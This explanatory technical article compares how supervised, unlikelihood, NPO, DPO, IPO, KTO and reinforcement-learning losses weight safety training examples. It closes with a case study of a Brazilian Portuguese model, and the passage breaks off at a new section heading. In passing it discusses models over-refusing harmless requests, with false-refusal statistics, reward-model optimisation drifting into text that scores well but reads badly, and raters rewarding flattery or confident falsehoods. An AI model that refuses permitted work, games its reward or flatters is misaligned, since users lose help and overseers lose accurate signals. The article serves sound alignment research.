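# Which misbehaviours safety fine-tuning corrects under supervised, unlikelihood, DPO and reinforcement-learning losses

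## What safety fine-tuning is and why its effect can run out

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model to make harmful or dishonest behaviour less likely. Developers need it because earlier training gives the model abilities without limiting how people use them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) write in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that a model that follows instructions will attempt any task within its abilities, including harmful ones, as long as someone can phrase the request.

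Safety fine-tuning makes many small numerical adjustments to a model. The developer chooses a formula, called the loss, that determines how large an adjustment each training example causes. For some examples the adjustment shrinks to almost nothing, and this can happen well before the behaviour is acceptable. A model can therefore still have a fault after safety fine-tuning even though the training log looks normal.

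### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

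Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below 0.00003. The formulas therefore nearly always use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

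The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For example, suppose a model has only three possible first tokens for its reply to a harmful request: "Sure" with a logit of 2, "Sorry" with a logit of 1, and "Step" (as in "Step 1") with a logit of 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must add up to one, changing one always changes at least one other, and this causes much of the trouble with safety fine-tuning.

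A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output on the training examples lies from what the developer wants. The gradient of the loss gives, for each of the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it), the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

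Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Each example's contribution has a direction, which makes some answer more or less likely, and a size. The gradient weight is the factor by which the loss scales that contribution. A loss's gradient profile describes how this weight changes with how well the model already handles the example. Two losses can have the same gradient direction on an example but very different profiles, so one can keep changing the model long after the other has almost stopped.

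### Where it comes in a model's training

Jain and colleagues divide training into pre-training, instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning, in that order. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Lambert explains that instruction tuning uses the same loss as pre-training but usually applies it only to the response, so the model does not learn to predict what users ask.

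In practice, training is often more complicated. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's R1 went through supervised training, reinforcement learning, more supervised training and a final mixed round of reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Developers can add safety examples at more than one of these stages, so safety fine-tuning is better defined by its purpose than by when it happens.

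### Four families of loss

The oldest approach, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on requests paired with good responses, such as a refusal to explain how to forge a prescription. This raises the probability of those responses. The data contains no harmful responses, so they become less likely only because the good ones become more likely.

Training can also lower the probability of a bad answer directly. The unlikelihood loss, -log(1-p), falls as the probability p of a bad token or answer falls. Gradient ascent has a similar effect because it maximizes the supervised loss on bad answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers their probability, but its effect weakens as a bad answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. These losses need examples of bad answers, which a well-behaved model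 doesn't readily produce. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small harmful dataset until it complied with harmful requests, then used its output as the examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. Training widens the margin, which measures how far the model has shifted, in log probability, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. A model that started out strongly favouring the rejected answer can therefore have a large margin and still give that answer more often than the preferred one.

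In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses to the developer's prompts, a scorer rates them, and the gradient step makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer is usually a reward model, a language model that developers have trained on human or AI judgements to output a single number. In the standard version, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead gives a probability of about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead about 95 per cent. Because the model writes the responses, developers don't need ready-made answers at the final stage, but they do need a collection of judgements to build the scorer.

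Lambert calls the reward model a proxy, and a model optimised hard against a proxy can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. They estimate it by sampling answers from the current model and averaging the difference between each answer's log probability under that model and under the reference model. A response that the reference model would hardly ever have written incurs a large penalty. A coefficient, β, sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

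GRPO, a popular variant, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. An answer gains or loses probability depending on how its score compares with the others in its group. This is on-policy training, meaning that the current model produces the answers. A rare fault therefore appears in the training data only if the model happens to commit it during training, whereas someone can deliberately add it to a dataset of pairs.

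### How often, how bad and how visible

People who discuss whether training "fixes the worst behaviour" tend to confuse three properties of a misbehaviour. Frequency is how often the model does it on a given kind of request. Severity is how much harm each occurrence causes. Visibility is how easily a human or machine rater can tell that something is wrong.

The severity of a misbehaviour often doesn't match how frequent it is or how easy it is to see. Instructions for making a bomb are severe, and any rater will spot them. A security hole in generated code can be just as severe, but a rater who does not run or audit the code will pass it. Flattery may appear in every second reply, do little harm each time and escape notice because raters enjoy it. People use the words "egregious" and "subtle" sometimes for severity and sometimes for visibility. Here, an egregious failure is both severe and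 easy to see, while a subtle failure is hard to see and may be trivial or disastrous.

A misbehaviour's frequency affects the loss through the model's own probabilities, and its visibility affects the loss through the labels or scores. Its severity has no separate effect. A DPO pair records which answer is better but not by how much. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives a numerical example with two pairs. In the first, the better option is ahead by 10 points of quality and the model is undecided. In the second, the gap is only 0.01 points, but the model strongly favours the worse option. The ordinary pairwise loss gives the first pair a gradient weight of about 0.5 and the second about 0.92, even though the second matters much less. The example comes from combinatorial optimisation, but the arithmetic is the same for any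 loss of this form.

A reward model can in principle give a catastrophic answer an extremely low score, but GRPO then removes much of that information. Suppose three of four sampled answers score 1 and the last scores 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the bad answer gets a value of about -1.73. It would get the same value if its score had been -100. Safety fine-tuning therefore most strongly corrects the behaviours with the largest gradient weight, which may or may not be the most dangerous ones.

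### Why a fault can survive training

Saturation is the fall of an example's gradient weight towards zero, whether or not the behaviour has been corrected. For pairwise losses, *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) gives the weight as one minus the model's current confidence that it has ordered the pair correctly, so the weight is near one when the model is confidently wrong and near zero when it is confidently right. DPO judges the order by how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues show from the gradient that DPO almost stops raising the safe answer's probability once it has gained somewhat more than the harmful answer's, even though safety calls for the safe answer to be near certain.

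Reinforcement learning saturates too. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) covers the benign case, in which a model solves a problem on almost every attempt. All the sampled answers get the same score, so none stands out from its group and the gradient vanishes. The same argument applies when the shared score is bad. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves the general point for a model whose attempts end in success, an acceptable fallback or an error. As the probability of any one outcome approaches one, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other outcomes. When 99 per cent of attempts end in error, the gradient can be at most a hundredth of its bound. Training therefore has as little effect on a model that almost always misbehaves as on one that almost always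 behaves well, and a developer cannot tell the two apart from the size of the gradient.

A fault that never appears in the safety data can look similar from outside, because training doesn't act on it directly either, but here the reason is that the loss has no example to weight. Jain and colleagues note that safety datasets are often much smaller and less varied than pre-training data, and generally in English, while the model can also handle other languages and unusual text formats. If a user writes a harmful request in one of these, whether the correction carries over depends on how the model generalises, which the loss does not directly control.

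Sometimes the training signal does not mark a misbehaviour as bad, even though the data contains examples of it and the gradient is large. If a rater scores a confident falsehood the same as a true answer, comparing the two gives no information about which is better. If the rater prefers the falsehood, each training step makes such falsehoods more common. Changing the loss does not fix this, because all four types rely on someone's judgement of which answers are good or bad. A loss that never saturates would make the problem worse, because it would keep pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

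The remaining cause is side effects on other answers. In the made-up model, suppose training pushes down "Step", the token that begins a reply going straight into harmful instructions. A gradient step that lowers the log probability of "Step" lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to the probability that token already has. With a step size of 1 applied to the logits, the probability of "Step" falls from 0.09 to 0.02. But "Sure" rises from 0.67 to 0.79 and "Sorry" falls from 0.24 to 0.19, so refusal also becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this shift of probability from unlikely options to likely ones the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

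The problem remains when training compares answers in pairs, because a loss that depends only on the gap between two answers barely constrains the probability of each. Suppose both start at 10 per cent, and training takes the preferred one to 5 and the rejected one to 1. The loss has improved, yet 14 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody rated. This fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement (Lambert calls it preference displacement). *ECHO* (2026) traces a more drastic failure to a similar lack of constraint. If the model's internal state shifts in the same way for preferred and rejected answers, a ranking loss barely changes. The shift can grow until the model's generated text collapses, while its ranking of unseen pairs still looks good.

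Training on one prompt also changes how the model responds to others, because all prompts run through the same parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, breaks this effect into three factors: how hard the loss pushes on the training prompt, how far the two prompts' logits respond to the same parameters, and how the second prompt's logits turn into probabilities. A model that learns to refuse "how do I kill my neighbour" can therefore also refuse "how do I kill a Python process".

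A developer who finds a fault still there after training needs to know which of these causes is responsible, because the repairs have little in common. A loss with a different gradient profile may fix saturation, but it will not help if the rater cannot recognise the fault. New prompts fill a gap in the data but may add side effects of their own. The question for each misbehaviour and loss is therefore whether training corrected the behaviour and, if not, whether the cause was saturation, missing data, a training signal that did not reflect the fault, or side effects on other answers.

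## How strongly each loss pulls on an example

A developer can work out on paper when a loss will saturate, and a very small model is enough to do it. Suppose a model receives one harmful request and has only two possible answers. It complies with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p. Each answer has a logit, and z is the compliance logit minus the refusal logit. With only two answers, the softmax becomes the sigmoid function σ:

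p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model complies half the time at z = 0, 999 times in 1,000 at z = 6.9, and once in 1,000 at z = −6.9.

Safety training should lower z, and the gradient weight is the rate at which the loss changes with z. Because p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the weight equals p(1 − p) times the rate at which the loss changes with p.

### Supervised training, unlikelihood and gradient ascent

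Supervised fine-tuning on the refusal uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong answer, which here is complying. The derivative of this loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives a weight of p. The weight is 0.999 for a model that almost always complies and 0.001 for one that almost always refuses.

The unlikelihood loss on compliance is also −log(1 − p), so its weight is also p. With only two answers, making one less likely is the same as making the other more likely.

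The two losses come apart once a third answer exists. Suppose the model gives plain harmful instructions with probability 0.90, refuses with probability 0.01, and otherwise gives the same instructions behind a disclaimer, with probability 0.09. Supervised training raises the refusal's logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that answer's own probability. Unlikelihood lowers the logit of the plain instructions by their probability and spreads a rise of the same total size over the other two answers. With a step size of 1 on the logits, the changes are:

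| Loss | Plain instructions (0.90) | Refusal (0.01) | Instructions with disclaimer (0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the refusal | −0.90 | +0.99 | −0.09 |
| Unlikelihood on the plain instructions | −0.90 | +0.09 | +0.81 |
| Gradient ascent on the plain instructions | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.09 |

Unlikelihood raises the disclaimed instructions nine times as much as the refusal, because they were nine times as likely to begin with. It also nearly stops once the plain instructions are rare, even if the refusal is rare too. If the plain instructions have a probability of 0.001, the disclaimed version 0.989 and the refusal 0.01, unlikelihood has a weight of 0.001, while supervised training still pushes the refusal up with a weight of 0.99.

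Gradient ascent on compliance minimizes log p, whose derivative is 1/p, so in the two-answer model the weight is 1 − p, the reverse of the supervised profile. It pushes weakly on a model that almost always complies and at nearly full strength on one that has almost stopped. Since log p has no lower limit, the push never ends. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood always push in the same direction, but unlikelihood's weight is p/(1 − p) times that of gradient ascent, so each gradient-ascent entry in the three-answer table is the unlikelihood entry divided by nine.

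### Expected reward

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the answers the model gives. If refusing earns Δ more than complying, raising p, the probability of complying, lowers the average reward at a rate of Δ, so the weight is p(1 − p)Δ. The weight is largest, at Δ/4, when p = 1/2, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Real language models behave similarly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. The constant depends on the answer's length and on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient can vanish on a prompt where every likely answer is bad. They extended the result to PPO, the reinforcement-learning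 algorithm developers have used most often for RLHF. In supervised training, by contrast, the gradient need not vanish until the loss is close to its minimum.

A KL penalty changes the weight to p(1 − p)(Δ − βm). Here m is the margin, which in the two-answer model is z_ref − z, where z_ref is the reference model's value of z. The push therefore also reaches zero when m equals Δ/β, however often the model still complies at that point.

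### DPO

DPO starts from the same penalized objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with its known solution: the best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from the other removes the rescaling factor. What remains is a formula for the reward gap, which is β times the margin. They put this gap into the standard formula for the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, and train the language model to make the recorded preferences likely. In the two-answer model the loss is

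−log σ(β(z_ref − z)) = −log σ(βm)

and its weight is βσ(β(z − z_ref)), or βσ(−βm). Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

At the first training step the model is still identical to the reference model, so z equals z_ref and the weight is β/2 whatever p is. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the four profiles look like this:

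| Loss | Weight | p = 0.999 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusal, or unlikelihood on compliance | p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Gradient ascent on compliance | 1 − p | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Expected reward | p(1 − p) | about 0.001 | 0.25 | about 0.001 |
| DPO, first step | βσ(β(z − z_ref)) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only comparisons along a row mean much. The learning rate multiplies a whole row, and developers tune it separately for each loss.

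DPO's weight on an example falls as the model moves away from the reference model and doesn't directly depend on how well the model behaves. At the same distance, DPO pushes a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 exactly as hard as one that complies 999 times in 1,000. This distance, or margin, is usually measured in nats. One nat corresponds to a change in probability by a factor of e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid in the weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 nats, 0.119 at 20 nats and 0.0067 at 50 nats. Small changes per token can produce margins of this size. Over a 100-token answer, 20 nats averages 0.2 nats per token, which changes each token's probability by a factor of about 1.22.

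How much the fading matters depends on how far the log-odds between the two answers have to move. In the two-answer model, they have to move only 6.9 nats to get from p = 0.999 to even odds, and DPO still has two thirds of its initial strength at that point. With full-length answers, the reference model might favour the harmful answer by 50 nats. DPO would then have about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength when the two answers became equally likely.

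Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's gradient weakens while a model is improving on the reference model but still prefers the bad answer. They also write that the gradient is small whenever the reference model is wrong enough. That cannot be true at the first step, where every pair has weight β/2. The gradient weakens later, because a model that starts out badly wrong must improve more before it prefers the good answer. In practice, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely reverses a ranking that the reference model had wrong.

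Other critics object that DPO keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart for too long. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that when judges always prefer the same answer in a pair, DPO drives the other answer's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. They confirmed this by training a model with three possible answers on three recorded preferences for 18,000 steps. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues that the DPO loss keeps rewarding a larger margin even though the theory behind DPO sets a finite target for it.

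These objections are compatible with saturation. DPO's weight never reaches zero, but it falls exponentially once the margin is large. Under plain gradient descent in the two-answer model, the margin then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At β = 0.1, each doubling of training adds about 7 nats. The margin can therefore grow without limit, but it can grow far too slowly to correct a model that started far from the desired behaviour.

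The margin m would have a finite target if judges disagreed and the dataset recorded every vote. If a share α of them prefers the refusal, the average weight is β(α − σ(βm)), which reaches zero at a margin of about 14 nats for α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. But Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets use one rater per pair or publish only the combined verdict, so the data usually don't provide this target.

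### Preference losses with other profiles

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and several related losses as different functions of the same margin. The slope of each function at an example's margin gives the weight on that example's gradient.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm). Its weight stays at β until the margin m reaches 1/β, then drops to zero. The original version also contains a supervised term, and the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that this term keeps raising the preferred answer's probability after the hinge's weight drops to zero.

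Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) to fix DPO's unlimited margins. In its common form the loss is (m − 1/(2β))², where m is the margin and 1/(2β) is its target. The weight on a pair is twice the distance between the two, so it grows linearly as the margin falls further below the target. If the margin exceeds the target, the loss pushes it back down. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant of IPO for safety training, on the grounds that DPO's implied rewards have no upper bound and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

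IPO still measures progress from the reference model, and with β = 0.1 its target is a margin of 5 nats. If the reference model is undecided, a trained model that reaches the target refuses 99.3 per cent of the time. If the reference model complied 999 times in 1,000, the trained model still complies 87 per cent of the time at the target, where the gradient is exactly zero. Reducing compliance to 1 per cent in that case would take a margin of 11.5 nats, and so a β of about 0.043.

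KTO, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, does without pairs. It trains on single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. For an undesirable answer, the loss that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define is

λ(1 − σ(β(k − r)))

Here r is the change in the answer's log probability relative to the reference model, k is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and λ is an adjustable weight. The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the loss pushes on the answer's log probability with strength λβσ(1 − σ), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at r = k. The push fades when the answer has become much less likely, as DPO's does, but also when it has become much more likely.

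Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since an example that stays hard to fit may have the wrong label. But they note that KTO can also fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary, and they suggest using a lower β and more passes through the data to counter this. When they replaced the bell-shaped curve with a DPO-like one, scores fell by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 11 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. Neither test measures harm, so KTO could score higher on both and still fail to learn from the hardest safety examples.

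The bell is centred on the reference model's behaviour plus the drift k, so a harmful answer that the model has always strongly favoured starts at the peak. In the two-answer model, though, the log probability of compliance hardly changes with z when p is near one, so an undesirable example alone still has little effect on a model that almost always complies. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, adding a desirable refusal gives the two examples a combined first-step weight of 0.025 at every value of p.

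The next table gives each loss's weight with β = 0.1, as a multiple of its weight at the first step. Distance is the margin for DPO, SLiC and IPO. For KTO, it is how far a single answer has moved in the wanted direction, relative to k. A negative distance means that training has made the example worse, and a negative weight means that the loss pushes against the wanted direction.

| Distance (nats) | DPO | SLiC, hinge only | IPO | KTO |
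|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.76 | 1 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0 | −3 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0 | −9 | 0.027 |

### NPO

NPO is what remains of DPO without the preferred answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it as a simple replacement for gradient ascent. Let ρ be the bad answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss in this convenient form:

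(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

The derivative of the NPO loss with respect to log p is 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), or 2σ(β log ρ). For gradient ascent the derivative is always 1, so NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by this factor. The factor starts at 1, when ρ is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. With β = 0.1, it is 0.24 after log p falls by 20 nats and 0.013 after a fall of 50.

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a smaller β makes NPO more like gradient ascent, and that the two coincide as β approaches zero. It sets β to 0.9, which makes the gradient fade abruptly as the example's log-probability falls. After a fall of 5 nats, the factor scaling the gradient is 0.02, compared with 0.76 at β = 0.1.

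In the two-answer model, NPO's full weight is (1 − p) times this factor. Its first step therefore has the same weakness as gradient ascent, with a weight of 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. Zhao and colleagues combine NPO on the harmful answer with supervised training on the refusal in a loss called DOOR. The supervised part contributes p to the first-step weight and the NPO part contributes 1 − p, so the total is 1 at every value of p. As the harmful answer becomes rarer, the NPO part shrinks, while the supervised part continues until the refusal is nearly certain.

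Supervised training pushes up the safe answer's logit with a net strength of one minus that answer's probability, so the push saturates only once the model gives the safe answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the push as always 1, which leaves out a simultaneous push that lowers all the logits, including the safe answer's own.

### Where severity enters

Of these weights, only the one for reinforcement learning has a term for how much harm an answer would do, the reward gap Δ. If a model is equally likely to explain how to forge a bus ticket and how to make a nerve agent, supervised training and unlikelihood push equally hard on both, and so does DPO if the margins are equal. A developer who wants the nerve agent examples to count for more has to repeat them or manually increase the weight on their loss.

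KTO's loss already includes such a multiplier, λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest raising λ for undesirable answers in tasks such as preventing toxic text, and giving extreme examples more weight if the feedback comes as ratings. By default, however, the same λ applies to every undesirable answer, regardless of severity.

*AMaPO* (2025) describes DPO with an offset (ODPO), which takes the reward difference between the two answers from a separate reward model and requires the margin to exceed it. Subtracting an offset Δ inside the sigmoid changes the weight to βσ(Δ − βm). With β = 0.1 and Δ = 5, the first-step weight is 0.099, compared with 0.05 in ordinary DPO. However severe the misbehaviour, the offset can never more than double the first-step weight. It has a much larger effect on saturation. At a margin of 50 nats, the weight is still 0.05, whereas in ordinary DPO it has fallen to 0.0007.

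IPO, by contrast, sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs whose answers differ little in quality and weakens it on pairs whose answers differ a lot. A pair that contrasts a refusal with nerve-agent instructions reaches its target after the same 5 nats as a pair whose answers differ only in politeness.

In RLHF the weight is p(1 − p)Δ, so a reward gap ten times as large gives a push ten times as strong. But it is hard to get a reward that measures harm, because reward models usually learn from comparisons, which record how consistently judges prefer one answer. If every judge prefers a refusal to both the bus-ticket answer and the nerve-agent answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite in both cases, by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument about unanimous preferences. They add that real reward models avoid infinite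 values because developers regularize them. The resulting gaps may reflect the regularization more than the danger. It would help to compare the two harmful answers with each other, or to score them against a written scale of harm.

GRPO then removes most of the information about severity from the reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels Δ. If a share h of the answers is harmful and each scores Δ below the others, a harmful answer gets the value −√((1 − h)/h), whatever Δ is. For a very large group, the overall weight becomes √(p(1 − p)), or 0.032 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. That is about 30 times the raw expected-reward weight, so the division also slows saturation. With groups of eight, most of this gain disappears because few groups contain both kinds of answer, and the average weight is about 0.003.

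Severity can still affect the update when one group contains several degrees of harm, but a catastrophic answer can then cause GRPO to reinforce a mildly harmful one. Suppose one of eight answers is catastrophic and scores −100, one is mildly harmful and scores 0, and six are good and score 1. GRPO gives the catastrophic answer an advantage of −2.65, the mildly harmful one +0.35 and each good one +0.38, so the gradient step reinforces the mildly harmful answer almost as strongly as each good one.

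### What the two-answer model leaves out

Real answers have many tokens, and the losses weight them differently. In supervised training and gradient ascent, the logarithm turns the answer's probability into a sum over tokens, so each token has its own weight. DPO and NPO add up the log probabilities first and give the whole answer a single weight, so harmless words in a harmful answer get the same weight as the dangerous ones.

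Unlikelihood pushes much harder when the loss is applied to each token than when it is applied to the answer as a whole. In the earlier case of a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the token-level loss gives every position a weight of 0.9. The whole-answer loss scales the entire push by roughly the answer's probability, which is below 0.00003.

Some published formulas give the gradient with respect to the probability, not the logits. In Tan's formula for DPO, the gradient for the rejected answer includes a factor of one over that answer's probability. This factor grows without limit as the probability falls, and Tan blames it for unstable training. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to explain why the preferred answer's probability often drops during DPO.

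The algebra is correct, but a network adjusts logits, and a probability p near zero changes very little when its logit changes. The derivative is p(1 − p), which cancels the division by p, so the gradient on any one logit never exceeds β in size. A bounded imbalance remains, because a rejected token with a low probability receives nearly the full gradient, while a preferred token that is already near certainty receives almost none.

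A model with only two answers also cannot show likelihood displacement or side effects through shared parameters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses likelihood displacement for losses that depend on the ratio between two answers. On side effects, Zhao and colleagues note that raising a safe answer and lowering a harmful one can both increase the logits of answers outside the training data if the gradients align.

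Adam, the standard optimizer, also rescales gradients. It divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient size, so multiplying a whole loss by ten makes almost no difference. The β in front of DPO's sigmoid also has almost no effect, but the β inside it still determines how quickly the weight fades. If every example saturates together, the gradients shrink and Adam enlarges the steps again. This may be part of why Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who trained with Adam, saw DPO reach its extremes within 18,000 steps.

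Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, which leaves each example's relative contribution unchanged. It therefore cannot restore the pull of an example that has saturated while others in the batch have not. Razin and colleagues used Adam, and reinforcement learning still had little effect on prompts whose rewards barely varied.

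## Harmful answers the model strongly prefers, under DPO and supervised training

DPO's weight shrinks as a model moves away from the reference model, so DPO should work least well on a model that starts out strongly preferring harmful answers. Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters, was such a model, refusing only about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests before safety training. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that they tried DPO three times on this model and its predecessor without success, and then got the model to refuse with supervised training.

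### Three attempts with DPO, then supervised training

The table lists the attempts on both generations of the model. The supervised result for the first generation comes from the same team's *Manacá-1B-Instruct* page on Hugging Face.

| Training | Generation | Data | Result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, attempt 1 | First | Pairs from a Portuguese text collection, none written by the model | Still complied |
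| DPO, attempt 2 | First | Good refusals paired with the model's own harmful answers | Refused 0 of 16 |
| Safety SFT | First | Refusals, help with harmless requests, general data | Refused 12 of 16 |
| DPO, attempt 3 | Second | About 28,400 third-party pairs, plus a second public dataset | Still complied |
| Safety SFT | Second | 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers, 1,700 general examples | Refused 212 of 218 |

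In the second DPO attempt, Menezes and colleagues set β to 0.1 and ran two rounds of training. The first, of 24 steps, had almost no effect. After the second, of 153 steps at twice the learning rate, the training log showed an accuracy of nearly 100 per cent and a reward margin of 1.03, which they call perfect. Yet the model refused none of the 16 test requests, and its answers did not change even on its training prompts.

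These training figures are weaker than they look. "Accuracy" here is the share of pairs in which the refusal has gained any ground on the harmful answer relative to the reference model. The logged reward margin is β (here 0.1) times the margin in nats and has no perfect value, so 1.03 means that the two answers had moved 10.3 nats apart. The refusals' own logged reward was +0.85, so on average they had gained 8.5 nats, which makes them about 4,900 times more likely, and harmful answers had lost 1.8 nats. With that gain, a refusal that started at a probability of one in a billion would still be at only about one in 200,000.

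The loss had not saturated either. At 10.3 nats, the sigmoid in DPO's weight is 0.26, compared with 0.5 at the first step, so the weight was still about half its initial value when training stopped. More steps might have changed the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can stop training too early because the log makes it look finished, which is a different problem from a saturated loss.

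Menezes and colleagues blame a mismatch between the metric and the behaviour. The metric compares the probabilities of two fixed texts, but when the model writes freely, whether it refuses depends largely on its first token. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and the first has an initial probability of 0.001. If training spreads the 8.5 nats evenly over the refusal, the first token's probability rises only to 0.0012 and the model keeps complying. If the first token gets 6.2 of those nats, its probability rises to about 0.5.

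The test can also miss progress. The sample code on the Hugging Face page always picks the most likely token, so a model tested this way could raise its probability of starting a refusal from 0.1 to 45 per cent without ever refusing. The test also used only 16 requests. By the Wilson method, which the team used for its final model, 0 refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 19 per cent.

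The supervised training used refusals as direct targets, following a method from the Japanese project LLM-jp, so how strongly it pushed the model toward refusing did not depend on a reference model. The final model refused 97.2 per cent of the 218 test requests (95 per cent confidence interval 94.1 to 98.7). An automatic detector counted the other six answers as failures. When the team read them, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure. They do not say what the sixth was.

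Reaching this result took three versions, because refusals spread to harmless requests. The first version, trained with only 200 general examples, refused all 16 harmful requests in a small test, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. With 1,700 general examples, false refusals fell to 23.5 per cent. Adding more examples of helpful answers, including answers to people trying to support a friend in crisis, reduced them to 11.8 per cent. In the larger final test, the model refused 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless requests.

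The team then varied only the share of general data, from 10 to 60 per cent of the mix. False refusals fell from 32.4 per cent at the lowest share to 5.9 per cent when general data made up half the mix. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent over the same range, a difference of two requests out of 16.

The Manacá results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the DPO and supervised runs differed in other ways. The third DPO attempt and the final supervised model started from the same instruction-tuned model, but the DPO pairs came from datasets made by others, while the team generated the supervised refusals for this purpose from 465 harmful requests. The supervised data also contained helpful and general examples, and the developers adjusted it after checking the model's own answers to each supervised version. The second DPO attempt used a learning rate of one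 millionth, which is low for training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model.

The fairest comparison is on the first generation, where supervised training produced 12 refusals out of 16 and DPO on the model's own answers produced none. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only 16 requests. Supervised training also raised false refusals there from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. But the data and the amount of training still differed, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole supervised training setup than for the supervised loss alone.

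### How far the DPO loss has to fall

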